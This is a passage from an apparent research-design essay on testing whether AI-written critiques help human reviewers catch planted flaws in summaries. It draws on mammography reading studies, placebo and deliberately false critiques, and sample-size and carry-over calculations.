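Both rates must count rejections for any reason, so that they measure the same thing. If a catch also required naming the planted flaw, a reviewer who decided by coin toss would name almost none and score about −50. The researchers should still report separately how often reviewers named the flaw.

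Reviewers' skill can fall even when $J$ stays the same. Signal detection theory, which models how people tell a signal from noise, usually assumes that the evidence a reviewer sees follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, unassisted reviewers who only lowered their standard for objecting until they rejected 23% of sound summaries would catch about 61% of the flaws, not 45%.

$J$ also depends on an assumption about costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are flawed, $B$ the benefit of rejecting a flawed one and $K$ the cost of rejecting a sound one. If help raises the two rejection rates by $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_S$, its average value per answer is

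$$\pi B\,\Delta_F - (1-\pi)K\,\Delta_S.$$

This is proportional to the change in $J$ only if $\pi B = (1-\pi)K$. When half the answers are flawed, this requires the benefit of a catch to equal the harm of a false alarm. When only 10% are flawed, the benefit must be nine times the harm. In 1,000 such answers, help that raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by 18 points would catch 18 more flaws and wrongly reject 162 more sound answers.

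Researchers should therefore publish both rates so that readers can weigh the two kinds of error for themselves. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, similarly advise readers to give more weight to the separate rates than to a single summary score. In breast screening, a missed cancer appears later and is harder to treat, while a false alarm leads to more tests and anxiety.

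### One radiologist with software, or two radiologists

Radiologists have run this kind of comparison for decades, because many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues tested whether software could replace the second reader. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that screeners had passed as normal, including 31 from women who were diagnosed with cancer within the next two years. One or two weeks later, the radiologists reread the mammograms with printouts on which the software had marked suspicious places.

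| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | Difference in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 32.2% | 16.9% | 15.3 |
| One radiologist with software | 42.1% | 23.9% | 18.2 |
| Two radiologists | 46.1% | 26.1% | 20.0 |

The software raised the share of cancers recalled by ten points, but raised $J$ by only three. With the software, radiologists recalled 30.7% of the 20 cancers that had left only minimal signs, compared with 23.9% of healthy women. Ciatto and colleagues point out that recalling women at random would have caught almost as many of those cancers.

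The two-radiologist row required no extra reading because the researchers paired the existing unassisted readings in all 171 possible ways and counted a recall if either radiologist had asked for one. A study of critiques could create a second-reviewer control in the same way. Pairs would have caught 54% of the cancers if the radiologists' misses had been independent, but they caught fewer because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect.

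The researchers also assumed that software could only add recalls, so they counted anything a radiologist recalled the first time as recalled the second time too. But on the cancers the software left unmarked, radiologists reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without it and only 31 with it. By a rough calculation, counting what they reported on those cancers would have reduced the gain from ten points to about two. A study of critiques should therefore score the reviewer's final verdict, even when the critique seems to have led the reviewer to drop a correct objection.

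Later trials randomised the women. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* describes the British CADET II trial, in which one reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, but the single reader recalled 3.9% of women and the two readers recalled 3.4%. Newer software did better in the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The trial compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading in more than 100,000 women. AI support raised the share of cancers caught from 73.8% to 80.5% and cut the reading workload by 44%, while 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. The researchers could count missed cancers because they followed the women until the next screening round.

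### Placebo critiques

A reviewer who sees comments may search harder because the comments suggest that something is wrong, or feel more capable because an AI is helping. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers told them to expect it to work badly. Researchers can separate such effects from the value of the critic's comments by including a placebo group, but not by using an unassisted group alone.

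The placebo has to be plausible. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) paired forecasts of electricity use with explanations written for other forecasts. These mismatched explanations raised confidence about as much as the real ones, and neither kind measurably improved accuracy. The judges were language models, so the study shows how to build the control but not how people would respond.

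A comment by a model that has read the summary but not the source text is a better placebo than a comment about a different summary, which reviewers would quickly notice. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* used such "blind" critiques of video captions, written by a model that had not seen the video. The researchers also altered good critiques in controlled ways, for example by changing "black, not white" to "blue, not white", removing a needed correction or inventing a fault in a correct caption. They then trained models on each kind of critique. Models trained on the original critiques picked the better of two captions 89.8% of the time, while those trained on the inaccurate critiques did so 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A study could use the same alterations on human reviewers without training a model.

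Another kind of placebo is true but uninformative. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to three groups of online workers. One group received useful explanations, such as that a pawn move attacks the king and rook at once. The placebo group was told only that the move was the most advantageous, and the third group received no explanations. The three groups were about equally satisfied. On later puzzles, the group with useful explanations scored 0.129, the group without explanations 0.110 and the placebo group 0.102. Only the difference between useful and placebo explanations was statistically significant. If a placebo makes people do worse, comparing the critic only with the placebo exaggerates the critic's benefit, so the study also needs an unassisted group.

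The chess result is uncertain because the researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts for being unfinished, slow or full of mistakes, and the explanations could have affected all three problems.

A study can also include deliberately false comments to measure how easily the critic's mistakes mislead reviewers. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. They invented the AI's results and attached a false warning to eight healthy X-rays. Radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 51.4% of readings of these eight X-rays without AI, and in 80.5% to 86.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI.

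The same method works with language models. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians trained in using AI could consult a model's advice on six cases. Those offered advice with errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those offered unaltered advice.

In the summary study, a comment from the blind model would usually be false, so the placebo group would also show how far people follow false criticism. The researchers would have to remove any comment that identified the planted flaw. They should also tell participants about the deception afterwards, as Bernstein and colleagues did, who had to exclude one of their six radiologists for partly seeing through the cover story.

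### How many reviews the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent reviews. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For 27% and 45%, the formula gives 108, and a slightly stricter version gives 111, so about 110 reviews of flawed summaries per group would be enough.

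Testing for a change in $J$ takes more reviews, because the false-alarm rates are also uncertain. If help raises the catch rate from 27% to 45% and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, each group needs about 130 reviews of flawed summaries and 130 of sound ones.

These numbers assume that every review is independent, which would require a new reviewer each time. Six reviews by one person give less information about reviewers in general than six reviews by different people. If each reviewer judges $m$ flawed summaries, and the correlation between two verdicts by the same person is $\rho$, the required number of reviews is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With six summaries and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. The study then needs about 195 reviews of each kind per group, or 33 reviewers per group.

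Using the same summaries repeatedly raises the number further. With 33 reviewers per group and 66 texts, three assisted reviewers see each version of a summary. If the critic happens to spot the flaw in one summary, all three benefit from the same comment. Adding more texts is therefore better than adding more reviews of the same texts. The analysis should also allow for differences among reviewers and among summaries. Lukassen and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which gives each repeated item its own level of difficulty. For the FindTheFlaws datasets, Recchia and colleagues widened their uncertainty estimates to account for sentences that came from answers to the same question.

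The comparison with the 30-minute group needs the most reviews. Distinguishing 45% from 36% takes about 460 independent reviews per group, four times as many as distinguishing 45% from 27%, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. A study large enough to show that help beats no help could easily be too small to show that it beats more time.

### The same reviewers or separate groups

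If each reviewer works both with and without help, differences in skill between reviewers largely cancel out and the study needs fewer people. Bernstein and colleagues found significant effects with only five radiologists because each read every X-ray under every condition.

The order in which reviewers work with and without help also matters. Ciatto and colleagues always had radiologists read with the software second, so practice or memory could have contributed to the improvement. Having half the reviewers start with help and half without balances out ordinary practice, but it doesn't remove the lasting effects of help. Suppose help raises the catch rate from 27% to 45%, and reviewers who start with help learn what to look for and later catch 37% without it. The average unassisted rate is then 32%, and help appears to add 13 points instead of 18. If they instead come to depend on the critic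 and later catch only 17% without it, the average is 22% and the apparent gain is 23 points.

Both kinds of carry-over are plausible. The DeepMind fact-checkers needed evidence less in later rounds, possibly because they had learned to find it themselves. Sánchez reports that after four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could explain the fall.

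Separate groups are the better choice here because they avoid carry-over. They are particularly important for the placebo, since a reviewer who has seen many false comments may distrust good ones afterwards. The researchers can recover some of the lost precision by having everyone judge a few summaries without help before assignment, then adjusting for those scores. The help can't affect scores collected before it, so this adjustment avoids the problem caused by adjusting for time.

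### Cost and artificial flaws

Running this many groups would be expensive. With 33 reviewers in each, the three 15-minute groups need about 300 hours and the 30-minute group about 200. Enlarging the assisted and 30-minute groups enough to compare them properly would bring the total to about 1,200 hours. That is a lot for testing one critic, but participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment on advice spent about 1,700 hours on research. Researchers with less money could run the three 15-minute groups first and add the 30-minute group only if the assisted group beats the other two.

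Planted flaws also save expert time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists needed 469 hours to rate 2,960 criticisms of research papers, or nearly ten minutes each. Checking whether a reviewer named a known flaw is much faster. Confirming that the summaries without planted flaws are sound is harder, and experts will miss some errors. But because the two versions of a summary differ only in the planted flaw, a missed error appears in both and tends to raise both rejection rates. Missed errors therefore make $J$ less precise but don't create an apparent benefit.

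A more serious objection is that planted flaws may be unlike natural ones, but researchers can include both. The FindTheFlaws datasets contain correct solutions alongside flawed ones, some with errors that models made unprompted and others with errors that experts wrote. The cancers in the Italian mammograms were also natural, and the researchers knew about them only because they became apparent later. The software marked ten of the 11 cancers that should have been visible at the time, but only five of the 20 that had left minimal signs. A study of critiques should also report results for easy and hard flaws separately, since the average depends on the mix.

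Reviewers may also become more suspicious when half of what they read is flawed. Ciatto and colleagues expected this in their test, where about a quarter of the women had cancer. Random assignment gives every group the same mix, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but neither rate predicts what would happen where flaws are rare. To learn that, the researchers would need a second, larger study on ordinary answers. Radiologists eventually ran such a study, MASAI, in which screening detected cancer in only five or six of every 1,000 women.
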